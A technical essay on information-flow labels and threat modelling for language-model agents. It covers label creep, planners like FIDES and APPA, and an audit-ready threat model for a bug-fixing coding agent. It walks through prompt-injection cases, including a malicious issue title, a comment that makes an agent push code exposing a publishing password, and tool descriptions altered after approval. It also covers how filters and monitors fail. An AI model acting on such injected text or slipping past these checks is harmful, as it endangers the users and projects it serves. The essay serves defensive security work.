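A label can also be a list of people. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cho may read one document, and Ben, Cho and Dev may read another. Only Ben and Cho may read text made from both. For integrity, the label is a list of possible writers instead, and the join merges the lists. If the same two groups can write to the documents, any of the four people may have contributed to the combined text. As an agent combines more data, the list of readers can only shrink and the list of writers can only grow.

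Costa and colleagues give two example policies. The first lets the agent take a protected action only if everything that went into the call is trusted. The second lets it send data only to people whom the data's label lists as readers. The second policy would stop the agent from sending the payroll file to an outsider, but it does not prevent prompt injection, since a stranger's email could still make the agent send a message.

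### One email in twelve steps

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a supplier's visit, and the job takes 12 steps. The agent reads the request, opens the project file, and at step 3 reads the supplier's email, which proposes a date. The remaining nine steps are tasks such as booking a room, inviting a colleague, and preparing an agenda from the project file.

The email enters the model's context at step 3 and stays there. If every later step inherits the label, 10 of the 12 steps are untrusted. Under the first policy, the agent can no longer book the room or send the agenda to the user's own manager.

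Now suppose an isolated model with no tools reads the email and returns only a date, which the policy permits the agent to use for scheduling. Only step 3 carries the label, and the agent can finish the job.

The permission matters as much as the isolation. *SPA* (2026) describes a system in which an isolated model's output inherits the labels of its inputs, because otherwise an attacker could remove the untrusted label from text by passing it through that model. Without the permission, the date would therefore still be untrusted. If the agent handled the date without reading it, and only the room booking and the invitation used it, 3 of the 12 steps would carry the label. But the policy would block the booking and the invitation, which are the main things the user asked for. If the agent had to use the date to choose its next step, everything that depended on that choice would inherit the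 label too.

Developers often start with selective labels. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) describes an agent that trusts email from the user's co-workers and distrusts email from other senders. That distinction is sensible, but a single outside email is enough to mark the whole session as untrusted. If one input in twenty comes from outside and the agent reads inputs at random, a session that reads 20 inputs has a 64% chance of including at least one from outside (1 − 0.95²⁰). For a session that reads 60, the chance is 95%. At that point, the label distinguishes sessions little better than a threat model that treats every input as untrusted.

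### Over-tainting in ordinary programs

The problem is much older than language models. In 1976, Dorothy Denning published the lattice model, which orders labels and gives combined data a label at least as high as that of each input. *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues, 2019) credits her and Peter Denning with pioneering ways to check a program's code for forbidden flows. Fenton studied monitors that track labels while a program runs.

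These researchers distinguish explicit flows from implicit ones. If a program copies a stranger's text into a variable, the flow is explicit. If it sets a flag to "yes" because the text contains a certain word, the flow is implicit, since the flag depends on the text but contains none of it. If the word is absent and the flag therefore stays at "no", the implicit flow is hidden. Taint tracking, the lightweight method that most security tools use, follows only explicit flows.

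Staicu and colleagues measured what the stricter methods cost in 56 JavaScript programs with known security problems. They defined a label creep ratio:

label creep ratio = assignments of labelled values ÷ all assignments

The ratio rose steadily during most runs, and its maximum averaged 20%. The researchers considered this fairly low and attributed it to their policies, which tracked only the data involved in each known problem. Taint tracking produced a ratio 45.4% smaller than a method that also followed implicit flows through the branches a program executed.

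Taint tracking caught every case in which hostile input could do damage. The researchers examined the additional reports from stricter tracking in five programs, and all were false positives. One program that parses database queries checks the query's type and then stores two fixed values. A strict tracker labels both values, although an attacker can influence only whether the program stores them, not what they are. This is over-tainting, in which a label spreads to data that the attacker cannot usefully influence. However, implicit flows did matter for some scripts that secretly identify a visitor's browser, so a tool that ignores these flows will miss some privacy leaks.

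An analyst can at least follow a JavaScript program line by line, but no code shows which parts of the context a language model used. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), developers can currently only assume that a model's output carries the labels of all its inputs, which leads to a "label explosion".

This cautious assumption is often right. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied calls to language models in programs from 2,103 families of open-source projects and found that only 12–14% of the values the programs inserted into prompts had no visible effect on the output. An agent's long context may well contain more unused material than these prompts did. Even so, some of the trouble in the 12-step session comes from correct labels. The supplier's email did determine the date of the room booking, so no improvement in tracking would remove that label.

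### FIDES and its hidden variables

Costa and colleagues built a planner called FIDES to slow the spread of labels. A planner is the part of the harness that decides what the model sees and passes on the model's tool calls. A basic planner adds every tool result to the context, so one outside email marks everything afterwards as untrusted. If adding a result would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES instead stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still see trusted results.

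Suppose a user asks the agent to send her three latest emails to a colleague on Slack. The model requests the emails, receives a variable name instead of their text, and puts that name in the call to the Slack tool. FIDES then replaces the name with the text. The colleague receives text written by strangers, but the model that chose the recipient never saw it. A policy can therefore require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message.

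If the user wants a summary, the planner can ask an isolated model to write one and store it in another variable. A hostile email could still make the summary false or empty, but it could not redirect the message.

A request such as "create a calendar event if any of the emails asks for a meeting" is harder to handle, because the planner needs information from the emails to choose its next step. FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to true or false, as masking does, and record this restriction in the label. The policy can then accept an untrusted true-or-false answer where it would refuse untrusted free text. If the answer is "true", the isolated model extracts the meeting details, which go to the calendar without the planner seeing them.

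The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. They labelled a type of field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so one attack through an email body made all email bodies untrusted. With the policy checks on, none of the attacks succeeded against either planner, while 152 succeeded against a basic planner without checks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with OpenAI's GPT-4o when there was no attack.

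| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

On average across the four settings, the checks reduced the basic planner's completion rate from 84% to 42%. FIDES with checks reached 50%, recovering about a fifth of the loss. It did worse than the basic planner on travel tasks, where the policy already allowed many actions in an untrusted context and the model struggled to use variables correctly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's average lead grew from 8 points to 16. Both models are much less capable than current ones, so mistakes with variables have probably become less common.

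A better model would still fail some tasks. Many of the banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy exists to prevent. Other tasks failed because the model read data carelessly. In one Slack task, it fetched a list of channels it did not need, which made its context untrusted.

An agent could sometimes complete a task because it had skipped relevant but untrusted data. In one case, a user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent looked only at the transaction amounts and did not read the subject lines, which were untrusted. Its context therefore stayed trusted, and it was allowed to change the password, but on weaker evidence than it could have had.

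Costa and colleagues tested a version that did not restrict the isolated model's answers to fixed types, because they judged the restriction unnecessary for most of the tasks. The results therefore show what hiding data can do, but they do not measure the effect of the restriction, which is what reduced the supplier example to a single untrusted step.

### Dividing the work among agents

A developer could also give the email to one agent and the room bookings to another, hoping the label stays with the first. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated many such arrangements in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They ran no language model, and their labels marked sensitive data, not untrusted data.

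For most of the experiments they generated 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each, in which some calls needed the results of others. They divided the calls among several agents and marked some of them as sensitive. An agent that made a sensitive call, or handled data from one, took on the high-sensitivity label and kept it. Nothing in the simulation could remove a label. Utility loss was the share of tool calls that introduced the label or ran under it:

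utility loss = high-sensitivity tool calls ÷ all tool calls

This measures how far labels spread, but not how many tasks fail, because a real policy might permit many of the labelled calls. Also, if 10 of the 20 calls are sensitive, the loss is at least 50% even when no label spreads.

The results depended on how the agents were connected. With five agents, the best results came from a mesh, in which every agent can contact every other directly, and from a layout built for each task with exactly the links that task needed. With four sensitive calls per task, utility loss was about 5 percentage points higher in a star, where messages pass through a central coordinator, and about 3 points higher in a ring. An agent that relays sensitive data still takes on its label, so longer routes affect more agents. Utility loss correlated very strongly with density, the share of possible links that exist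 (−0.96), though this was across only nine layouts.

Somebody has to monitor each direct link, and a mesh grows from 10 links with five agents to 190 with twenty. Using more agents reduced the loss, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them, for example by having one agent handle all the banking.

Some loss remained even in the layout built for each task, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone cannot prevent it. This was nearly certain from the start, because a task that needs a sensitive result must pass it to a later call, and the simulation had no way to remove the label. The more useful finding is that the layouts differed from the ideal by only a few points in the four-call example. The join works the same way for integrity, so an untrusted label would spread along the same routes. How often this spread began would depend on how much outside text the agents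 read, which the simulation cannot show.

### Keeping only the labels that matter

One remedy, called permissive propagation, is to give an output only the labels of the inputs that influenced it. Costa and colleagues describe a version by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies the messages that influenced a response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone. The new response was usually about as useful as the original and could carry a less restrictive label.

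Xu and colleagues' tool, Sightline, estimates which inputs the output used without generating anything again. It does this by examining the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one part of the text to another. Because a model often attends to an input without using it, Sightline learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate use. Its developers then set a threshold so that it should miss no more than a chosen share of the real flows.

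They tested this on AgentDojo with an agent based on Qwen3-8B, a small model. Sightline removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, compared with 38.3% for the closest rival, and its miss rate was 3.9% per episode. An integrity policy using Sightline's labels blocked all 34 of the tool calls that carried out an attack, although 34 attempts are too few to rule out a failure rate of a few percent.

In a miss, untrusted data loses its label and can then lead to a protected action. Xu and colleagues proved that an input can decide the output even when it receives little attention, so any method that discards labels because attention is low can make mistakes. Their limit on misses is an average, and it assumes that new calls resemble the ones they used to set the threshold, but an attacker has a strong reason to write something that doesn't resemble them.

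Graded labels record how much information passed through, rather than only whether any did. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) uses five levels, from outputs that preserve an input fully to outputs that contain nothing of it. *GIF* (2026) measures how much small changes in a model's representation of an input shift the model's predictions. A policy could then block only large flows of information.

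However, the amount of information is a poor guide to the danger. When an isolated model confirms that a stranger's account is the right colleague to add to a project, it passes on only one bit. The measurement can also fail when it matters most. Suppose a stranger's message leads a model to answer "approve" with 99% confidence. Small changes to the message would barely alter that answer, so *GIF*'s signal is close to zero, although the message decided everything. Xu and colleagues set several methods to miss 5% of real flows overall. All of *GIF*'s misses fell among the fifth of outputs about which the model was most confident, where it missed 27.4%. Sightline missed 10.1% of the flows in that group. (Xu and colleagues wrote their own implementations of the rival methods.)

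### Isolation and endorsement

With permissive propagation, the supplier's email stays in the agent's context. If the email contains a hostile instruction that takes effect at step 6, the software has to detect that step 6 used the email. With isolation, the model that performs step 6 never receives the email, so there is no influence to detect.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a system in which an isolated sub-agent can keep using tools after it reads untrusted data, within the limits its label sets. The main agent receives a sealed result, which it cannot read without taking on the label itself. It can pass the result along unopened, but someone may eventually want it to act on the contents.

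That requires endorsement, a controlled step that treats selected untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. Declassification is the equivalent for secrets and permits a specified release of sensitive data. In the supplier example, the endorsement covers one date and one purpose. If the date must fall within the next year, the supplier has 365 choices, or about 8.5 bits of influence. A hostile supplier can pick an inconvenient day but cannot ask for the user's files. If the agent also used the date to decide when the supplier's building pass expires, the supplier could do more harm with the same 8.5 bits, so the endorsement should not cover that use.

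*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that a signature proves where data came from, not that it is safe or correct, so an agent should not trust signed data automatically. The paper does allow that a signature from a known maintainer might justify a narrower label.

The person or program that grants exceptions also becomes a place where security can fail. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) prove that their system never sends protected records to an unauthorised recipient unless its declassifier makes a mistake. The declassifier is a separate language model that compares the protected records with the proposed message and answers with one word. It is easier to test than a whole agent, but the proof does not show that its answers are correct.

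### Recovering from a blocked action

Most systems of this kind refuse an action whose labels fail the check and leave the agent to decide what to do next. Under the join rule, reading more data cannot help the action pass, because a label can only become more restrictive. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) found that an agent completed 42.7% of harmless AgentDojo tasks when a monitor refused every action its policy could not confirm was safe, and 85.1% when the monitor could hold such actions and decide later.

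*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the cautious labels but gives the agent ways to continue. When APPA blocks a call, it searches for steps allowed by the policy that would resolve the problem. The agent might complete a missing prerequisite, or ask a designated authority to approve that exact call once. It might also run the data through an approved transformation, such as one that removes personal details, or do the risky reading in a separate branch.

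A branch is a temporary copy of the agent's session. It starts with the parent's labels, because otherwise the agent could remove the labels from secret data by opening a branch. Before the branch reads anything untrusted, the parent fixes the form of the answer. A support agent handling a public bug report might allow a ticket number, a severity level and a component name, each from a limited range. APPA checks the answer and discards the branch. If the policy accepts the values as trusted, the parent's labels don't change. Discarding a branch does not undo its outside actions, such as sending an email.

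APPA checks the label a call would produce as well as the session's current label. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A monitor that checked only the current label would allow the call and detect the problem after the email had been sent.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on two benchmarks. The models completed 87–91% of tasks on one, which they describe as long business workflows, and 64–77% on the other. No attack succeeded in 1,320 episodes. On the business tasks, one model completed 88% with the full system, 56.5% without branches and 35.0% without the suggested steps. No attack succeeded in those reduced versions either, so the recovery routes mainly affected how many tasks the model completed.

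Two set-ups based on FIDES completed only 36–46% of the business tasks and let attacks through in 26–35% of episodes. But Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the policies for these set-ups, and those policies lacked many of the rules that the benchmark tests, such as exactly who may receive a file. On the other benchmark, FIDES set-ups completed more tasks than APPA with one of the three models, though they also let some attacks through.

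APPA checks the form of a branch's answer but not whether it is true. An attacker can therefore write a bug report that gets itself rated critical, since "critical" is a permitted value. The supplier's date has the same weakness. An auditor can find this weakness by reading the policy, whereas nobody can list in advance the flows that Sightline will miss. For each value that the policy endorses, the auditor can ask what a stranger could achieve by choosing the worst one allowed. A stranger who controls the date could cause a meeting to be held on a bad day, and one who controls a bank account number could receive a payment by supplying their own number in the correct format.

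## Writing a threat model for a language-model agent that an audit can test

Information-flow software enforces the labels that developers give it, so somebody first has to work out who can write each input. A team can do this for an agent in seven steps:

1. List every channel through which text reaches the language model's context.
2. For each channel, record who can write to it, what access that takes, and what evidence supports both answers.
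3. State what attackers can do once the language model has read their text.
4. List the protected actions.
5. Give each exclusion a reason, and name the person responsible for the risk it leaves.
6. State what a report has to demonstrate.
7. List the changes that reopen the threat model.

The threat model in *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), a set of tests for attacks on agents, covers several of these steps in a few sentences. The attacker can write retrieved content and tool outputs but cannot edit the system prompt or the defences' code. The attacker succeeds if the language model reveals a planted secret, prints a certain marker or chooses a forbidden action. That is enough to score an experiment, but a working agent's threat model needs finer divisions, because the agent's "tool outputs" may include both a stranger's web page and the company's own records.

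### An agent that fixes bugs

Suppose a company with six programmers maintains an open-source barcode reader in a public GitHub repository. When one of them asks the agent to fix a bug, it reads the issue, looks things up, writes a fix and pushes it to a new branch. Two programmers must approve the fix before it reaches the protected branch, from which the company publishes releases. The agent can also read a private repository of customers' code. It keeps no notes between sessions.

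The company's servers automatically test every new branch. These tests can read the password for publishing releases, but tests of outsiders' pull requests cannot. The agent searches a database of known bugs through a tool server, an outside program that offers tools to agents and describes each one in text that the language model reads.

The team's first draft lists ten channels.

| Channel | Who can write to it | Access needed | Evidence | Label |
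|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's prompt | The programmers | Two approvals | Branch settings | Trusted |
| User's request | The programmers | A company login | Access list | Trusted |
| Protected branch | Anyone whose change two programmers approve | Two approvals | Branch settings and merge history | Trusted |
| Outside pull requests | Anyone | A free GitHub account | A test from a new account | Untrusted |
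| Issue titles and comments | Anyone | A free GitHub account | A test from a new account | Untrusted |
| Dependency documentation | Authors of the 140 packages the barcode reader uses | A publishing account for one package | Package list | Untrusted |
| Web pages | Anyone | A website, or a page that accepts posts | Harness code, which allows any address | Untrusted |
| Tool descriptions | The tool server's vendor | Control of the server | A programmer read them before approving the server | Trusted |
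| Tool results | The vendor and people who submit bugs | A free account with the vendor | A test submission | Untrusted |
| Environment variables | Repository administrators | Access to the project's settings | Settings page and start-up script | Trusted |

An auditor can check the entries in the evidence column. To test the "issues" row, for example, the auditor can open a new account, post a comment, and see whether the comment appears in the agent's context.

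The team should compile the list from the harness's code, because people easily forget text that arrives unrequested, such as issue titles. *The first real standard for AI security* (2026) describes how the researcher Adnan Khan showed that a GitHub issue title could compromise releases of Cline, an AI coding tool. The title got a language model to install a malicious package, through which an attacker could reach the passwords for publishing Cline's extension. A threat model that listed only comments would have missed this attack.

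GitHub already has much of the evidence about authors. Its system for running agents on repositories labels each item by its author's relationship to the project and whether anyone has merged it. Merged changes rank highest, whoever wrote them, followed by content from the project's owners, members and collaborators, then content from outside contributors, and finally content from people with no history. Maintainers set a minimum level, and GitHub's software removes anything below it before it reaches the language model.

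By default, agents on public repositories see only content from owners, members and collaborators, along with merged changes and a few other trusted items. That would be too strict for the barcode company, since most of its bug reports come from strangers. GitHub's *Example* of automated repository maintenance lowers the minimum trust level for a similar reason, so the agent can see outside contributors' issues. Private repositories have no minimum by default, and everything in them ranks as approved, including any customer email an employee pastes in.

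### What one comment can do

The team assumes that anyone whose text reaches the agent through an untrusted channel controls every tool call for the rest of the session. This attacker still cannot change the harness, the agent's permissions or the two-approval rule. GitHub's *Security Architecture* similarly assumes that an adversary may take over parts of the system and make them do anything their existing privileges allow. Because the team assumes this much control, it doesn't have to revise the threat model each time it switches to a language model that is better or worse at resisting attacks.

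The team might hope to assume less because the system prompt tells the agent to ignore instructions in comments. Alpay and Alpay distinguish this kind of warning, which leaves the hostile text in the context, from software that removes the text or rejects the forbidden action. They derive an upper limit on the risk that an attack succeeds:

risk ≤ r × (q + (1 − q) × δ)

Here q is the chance that the hostile text reaches the language model, δ is the chance that the model attempts the forbidden action without seeing that text, and r is the chance that a final check misses the attempt. Suppose a filter lets through 2% of hostile comments, δ is 0.1%, and the final check misses one attempt in ten. The limit is then 0.1 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001), or about 0.21%. If a warning replaces the filter, all the hostile text reaches the model, so q is 1 and the limit is 10%.

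An auditor can estimate q by posting test comments and counting how many get through. But the estimate covers only comments like those in the test, and an attacker may find a kind that the filter always misses. Even if each attempt had only a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made 500 independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

The team then lists four protected actions:

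- changing the protected branch or publishing a release
- running code that can read the publishing password
- sending passwords or private code outside the company
- changing the project's settings or anyone's access

The list includes posting a comment that contains private code, but not posting a comment in general, because anyone can do that. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes the GitLost case, which the firm Noma Security disclosed in July 2026. In that case, a public issue steered an agent that could read private repositories and post public comments. A team that classified each tool separately as safe or dangerous could easily have approved both abilities.

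### Exclusions, reports and changes

The team excludes four kinds of finding. The real document should give a person's name in the last column.

| Exclusion | Reason | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that need control of an environment variable | Whoever can set one can also turn off the two-approval rule | Repository administrator |
| Attacks from a stolen company account | The company handles these through two-factor login and a separate response plan | IT manager |
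| A language model that someone tampered with during training | The company cannot inspect the training data | Engineer who chooses the provider |
| Bad fixes that no attacker caused | These are ordinary bugs | The two reviewers |

Naming someone as responsible for a risk is useful only if that person can do something about it. The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility among language-model developers, companies that deploy agents, suppliers of tools and harnesses, outside services, and users. It wants the guidance for each group to cover the parts that group controls. For example, the IT manager can require two-factor login, but GitHub controls how its filter treats a stolen account. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, acknowledges that comments from a maintainer's stolen account would still rank as approved.

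A report has to identify the channel, the attacker's initial access and the protected action that follows, and the finding has to pass the capability test. It should also include a comparison, because agents sometimes do odd things without any attack. Alpay and Alpay pair each hostile text with a harmless one and subtract the rate of the action with the harmless text from the rate with the hostile text. If the agent runs unrequested code in 9 of 20 sessions with a hostile comment and 1 of 20 with a harmless one, the attack accounts for 40 percentage points. One clear success may be enough to support a finding when the action is serious, but the comparison helps show that the comment caused it.

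The team reopens the threat model when someone adds a tool or a channel, gives the agent a memory, changes who can write to a channel, or gives the agent or its branches access to a new password. Software can detect some of these changes. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* describes a short code computed from a workflow's trust settings, such as its minimum level and list of blocked users, so a different code means that somebody has changed those settings. The code would not show that the test servers had gained access to a new password, so a person has to watch for that.

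### A comment and an environment variable

In the first report the company receives, a programmer asked the agent to fix a crash, and a stranger's comment on the issue made the agent push extra code to its new branch. The servers tested the branch automatically, which gave the stranger's code access to the publishing password.

This counts as a vulnerability under the team's threat model because it lets the stranger run code where it can read the password. The stranger could already get code onto the company's servers by opening a pull request. If tests of the agent's branches had no access to the password, the auditor should probably record an ordinary bug instead. The company can therefore fix the vulnerability by keeping the password away from those tests, without making the agent immune to comments.

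Another researcher reports that changing the environment variable that controls where the agent downloads packages makes it install a malicious one. Only repository administrators can set the variable, so the team's exclusion applies. Anthropic used the same reasoning to trust environment variables in its code review prompt, but here the team has checked who sets them.

The check is necessary because some projects put strangers' text into environment variables. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *GitHub Actions Integration for Agentic Workflows* (2026), an automated audit of workflow templates, found that issue titles and bodies reached the agent this way. If the barcode company adopted such a template, an attacker would need only a free account to attack through the issue title, so the exclusion would not cover that attack.

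### A tool that changes after approval

The company approved its tool server in March, after a programmer read the tool descriptions. In June, an auditor finds that the vendor can replace a description at any time. The vendor could use a new description to instruct the agent to include private code in its searches, which go to the vendor.

One auditor might reject this finding because the table labels tool descriptions as trusted. Another might accept it because the programmer never read the new text. The label supports the first auditor and the table's evidence column supports the second, so the threat model has a gap.

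| Finding | Total threat model | Empty threat model | The team's first draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comment makes the agent push code | Counts | Does not count | Counts |
| An attack needs control of an environment variable | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| A tool description changes after approval | Counts | Does not count | Unclear |

Under the total threat model, a strict capability test would reject all three instead. Neither the total nor the empty threat model could have exposed the gap, because every finding gets the same result under each. The team's draft failed on a particular row, so they know what to change.

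DZone's *AI Agent Tool Trust* reports an attack of this kind, which Microsoft's security team described in June 2026. An organisation had reviewed and approved a tool server, and every individual call looked normal, but the attack worked because the tool's description and other details had changed after the review. Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced. Schneider writes in *Why MCP security is different* that most programs that connect to these servers do not ask for approval again when a description changes. The operator of a remote server can change the description at any time, while a server installed on the user's own machine needs an update first.

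The team replaces the row with two. The first lists the descriptions that the programmer approved as trusted, and the evidence is now a saved copy of their full text. The second lists any description that differs from the copy as untrusted, since the vendor or someone who has broken into the vendor's systems could have written it. The harness refuses to load a changed tool until a programmer approves it. The team also adds "a tool definition changes" to the list of events that reopen the threat model, and makes the engineer who installed the server responsible for reviewing the changes.

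Free software can do part of this. Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol* page offers a program that records a server's configuration on first use and requires manual approval of updates. What the program records matters because a tool's definition also includes parameters and other fields that an approval window may not display. In a personal project, *hardened-mcp-server*, the programmer jkelly-dev1 found that recording only what the approval window showed would catch one of eight cases. An auditor should therefore change each field in turn and check whether the harness detects the change.

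The new rows do not stop an approved tool from changing its behavior while its description stays the same. For instance, the vendor could start storing the agent's searches. The team already treats the tool's results as untrusted, but it has to decide separately what the agent may send to the vendor.

### Checking the threat model

A chance disagreement between auditors revealed the gap. The team can look for more gaps deliberately by having two auditors classify the same 30 findings independently. Ideally, neither auditor helped write the threat model, since anyone who did will remember what they meant.

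Suppose both auditors call 9 findings vulnerabilities and both reject 15. Each also accepts 3 that the other rejects. They agree on 24 of 30, or 80%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because each auditor accepts 40% of the findings. Two people who accepted 40% at random would agree 52% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

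κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ 0.48, or about 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The six disputed findings are more useful to the team than the score, because each probably points to an unclear row or exclusion.

Two auditors who report everything under a total threat model would agree on all 30 findings. Chance agreement would also be 100%, so the formula for κ would give zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The team therefore needs to see some findings reported and some not. It should include a few known vulnerabilities and a few ordinary bugs in the set, because otherwise a one-sided result might only reflect a one-sided sample.

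Auditors can agree and still be wrong, so the team also counts real incidents that began in a channel it had labelled trusted or excluded. One attack through an environment variable would be enough to reconsider excluding that channel. A count of zero is weaker evidence, because the team may not notice every incident, and even if one session in a hundred had one, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 300 sessions.

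Teams should choose their definition of an incident for this count carefully. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published practices for handling incidents with AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. They treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed by the attacker, so it falls outside the definition. This definition suits studies of agents that misbehave on their own, but a team that used it for its log would leave out the attacks it most needs to count. The agencies' idea of recording near-misses is useful for this log, which could include malicious changes that a reviewer catches just before merging them.

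The opposite mistake, labelling too much as untrusted, rarely causes an incident. Teams can look for it in logs like GitHub's, which record each item the filter removes, its author and the reason for removal. The *DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (2026) lists 439 such events, 430 of them involving issues. A team with a similar log could read a sample and count the ordinary bug reports that the agent needed.

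### Where published guidance is specific

The Frontier Model Forum's brief from June 2026 describes three ways to attack an agent: prompt injection, gradual poisoning of its memory, and compromised tools. This is only a list of threats, but some of the advice that follows is specific enough to test. The Forum recommends limits on tools and actions that nobody can override by manipulating the agent's context. An auditor can test these limits by putting hostile text in the context. The Forum also relates a tool's risk to what data it can read, what it can change and whether it can communicate externally, and an auditor can check all three for every tool.

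Other parts of the brief are harder to audit. For example, the Forum suggests that companies validate inputs and outputs but doesn't describe what a valid input is. It also acknowledges that many agent security problems have no standard tests.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance, has both a list of threats and a standard for testing. OWASP (2025) presents the list, its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, as a shared language. According to Polygraf AI, a security company, the categories include "Agent Goal Hijack" and "Tool Misuse". The comment that made the agent push code fits "Agent Goal Hijack", but so would a comment that made the agent reply rudely, and the category alone does not help an auditor decide which one is a vulnerability. Infosecurity Magazine's *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security* recommends comparing an agent's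 planned uses with the categories early on. This would be a good way to check the barcode company's list of channels for omissions.

OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard is much more specific. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements at three levels, and OWASP intends auditors to be able to verify every one. One requires an agent's credentials to rotate on a defined schedule, which an auditor can check by comparing the logs with the schedule. Another covers the changed tool description almost exactly. It requires programs that connect to tool servers to keep a hash or saved version of each tool's definition, and to obtain approval again before anyone uses a changed tool. If the barcode company had followed this requirement, the auditor would have had no finding to report in June.

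The standard also requires a person to approve privileged or irreversible actions, such as merging or deploying code. Its examples do not include pushing code to a new branch, which would be harmless in most projects and was dangerous at the barcode company only because of the password. OWASP leaves this judgement to the team, since the standard does not define a method for assessing risk.

NIST has less that an auditor can use for agents so far. It plans to adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI systems. As of October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed single agents and groups of agents as proposed use cases. (The US government now calls AI "super intelligence.") Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that organisations that wrote to NIST most often favoured extending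 existing frameworks, as NIST plans to do, over building a new one. Controls from the catalogue would give auditors familiar things to check, such as who can change the project's settings.

NIST's request for those comments, reproduced in *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, usefully divides risks into those from hostile data, those from insecure language models, and those from language models that cause harm with no attacker involved. The barcode company's threat model covers hostile data and assigns the other two kinds of risk to named people.

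In late October, NIST also published ten principles for agents' identities and permissions. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and that the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. An auditor can test revocation by revoking a credential and then trying to use it, and can test the record's protection by telling the agent to edit its own log. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet every principle, and it has not yet published its detailed guide.

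An identity record shows which agent pushed the code and which programmer started that agent, but it won't show that a stranger's comment caused the push unless it also includes the source of the text the agent read. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* reports that NIST's project includes tracking the sources of prompts and data, so later guidance may help with this.

### Who does the labelling

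*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agents in commercial or public use as of April 2026 and found none that lets users label data as trusted or untrusted, although eight of the academic papers in its survey propose it. Sixteen of the agents let users limit where the agent can act, 15 ask users to approve actions, and 14 let users write rules. Wang and colleagues attribute the absence of labelling partly to the effort it takes but mostly to a mismatch with how people think, since few users reason about where each piece of data came from.

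This is a good argument against giving the job to users, but it applies less to a team that labels ten channels once. The person who maintains the harness can list the channels, and a repository administrator can find out who writes to each. For an agent as simple as the barcode company's, this might take a day or two, plus some time whenever a change means the threat model has to be revisited.

Labelling individual items takes more work than labelling whole channels. GitHub avoids most of that work by taking labels from account records it already keeps, which shows that labelling items can work in a real product when nobody has to do it by hand. No similar records exist for web pages or the documentation of 140 packages, so the barcode company gives each of those channels a single label and accepts that it will distrust some harmless text.

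A maintainer still has to approve exceptions, and can do so by adding a label to a stranger's issue. Reading each of the 430 filtered issues for one minute would take about seven hours, or less if the log lists some issues more than once. An optional GitHub setting also lets maintainers approve an item with an emoji reaction, by default a thumbs-up or a heart. This is quick, but people often use those reactions to thank someone for a comment, and a maintainer who does so would also approve the comment for the agent.

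An auditor should also test what happens if the author edits the comment after a maintainer has approved it. If the approval carries over to the new text, the project has the same gap as the company that approved a tool description in March.
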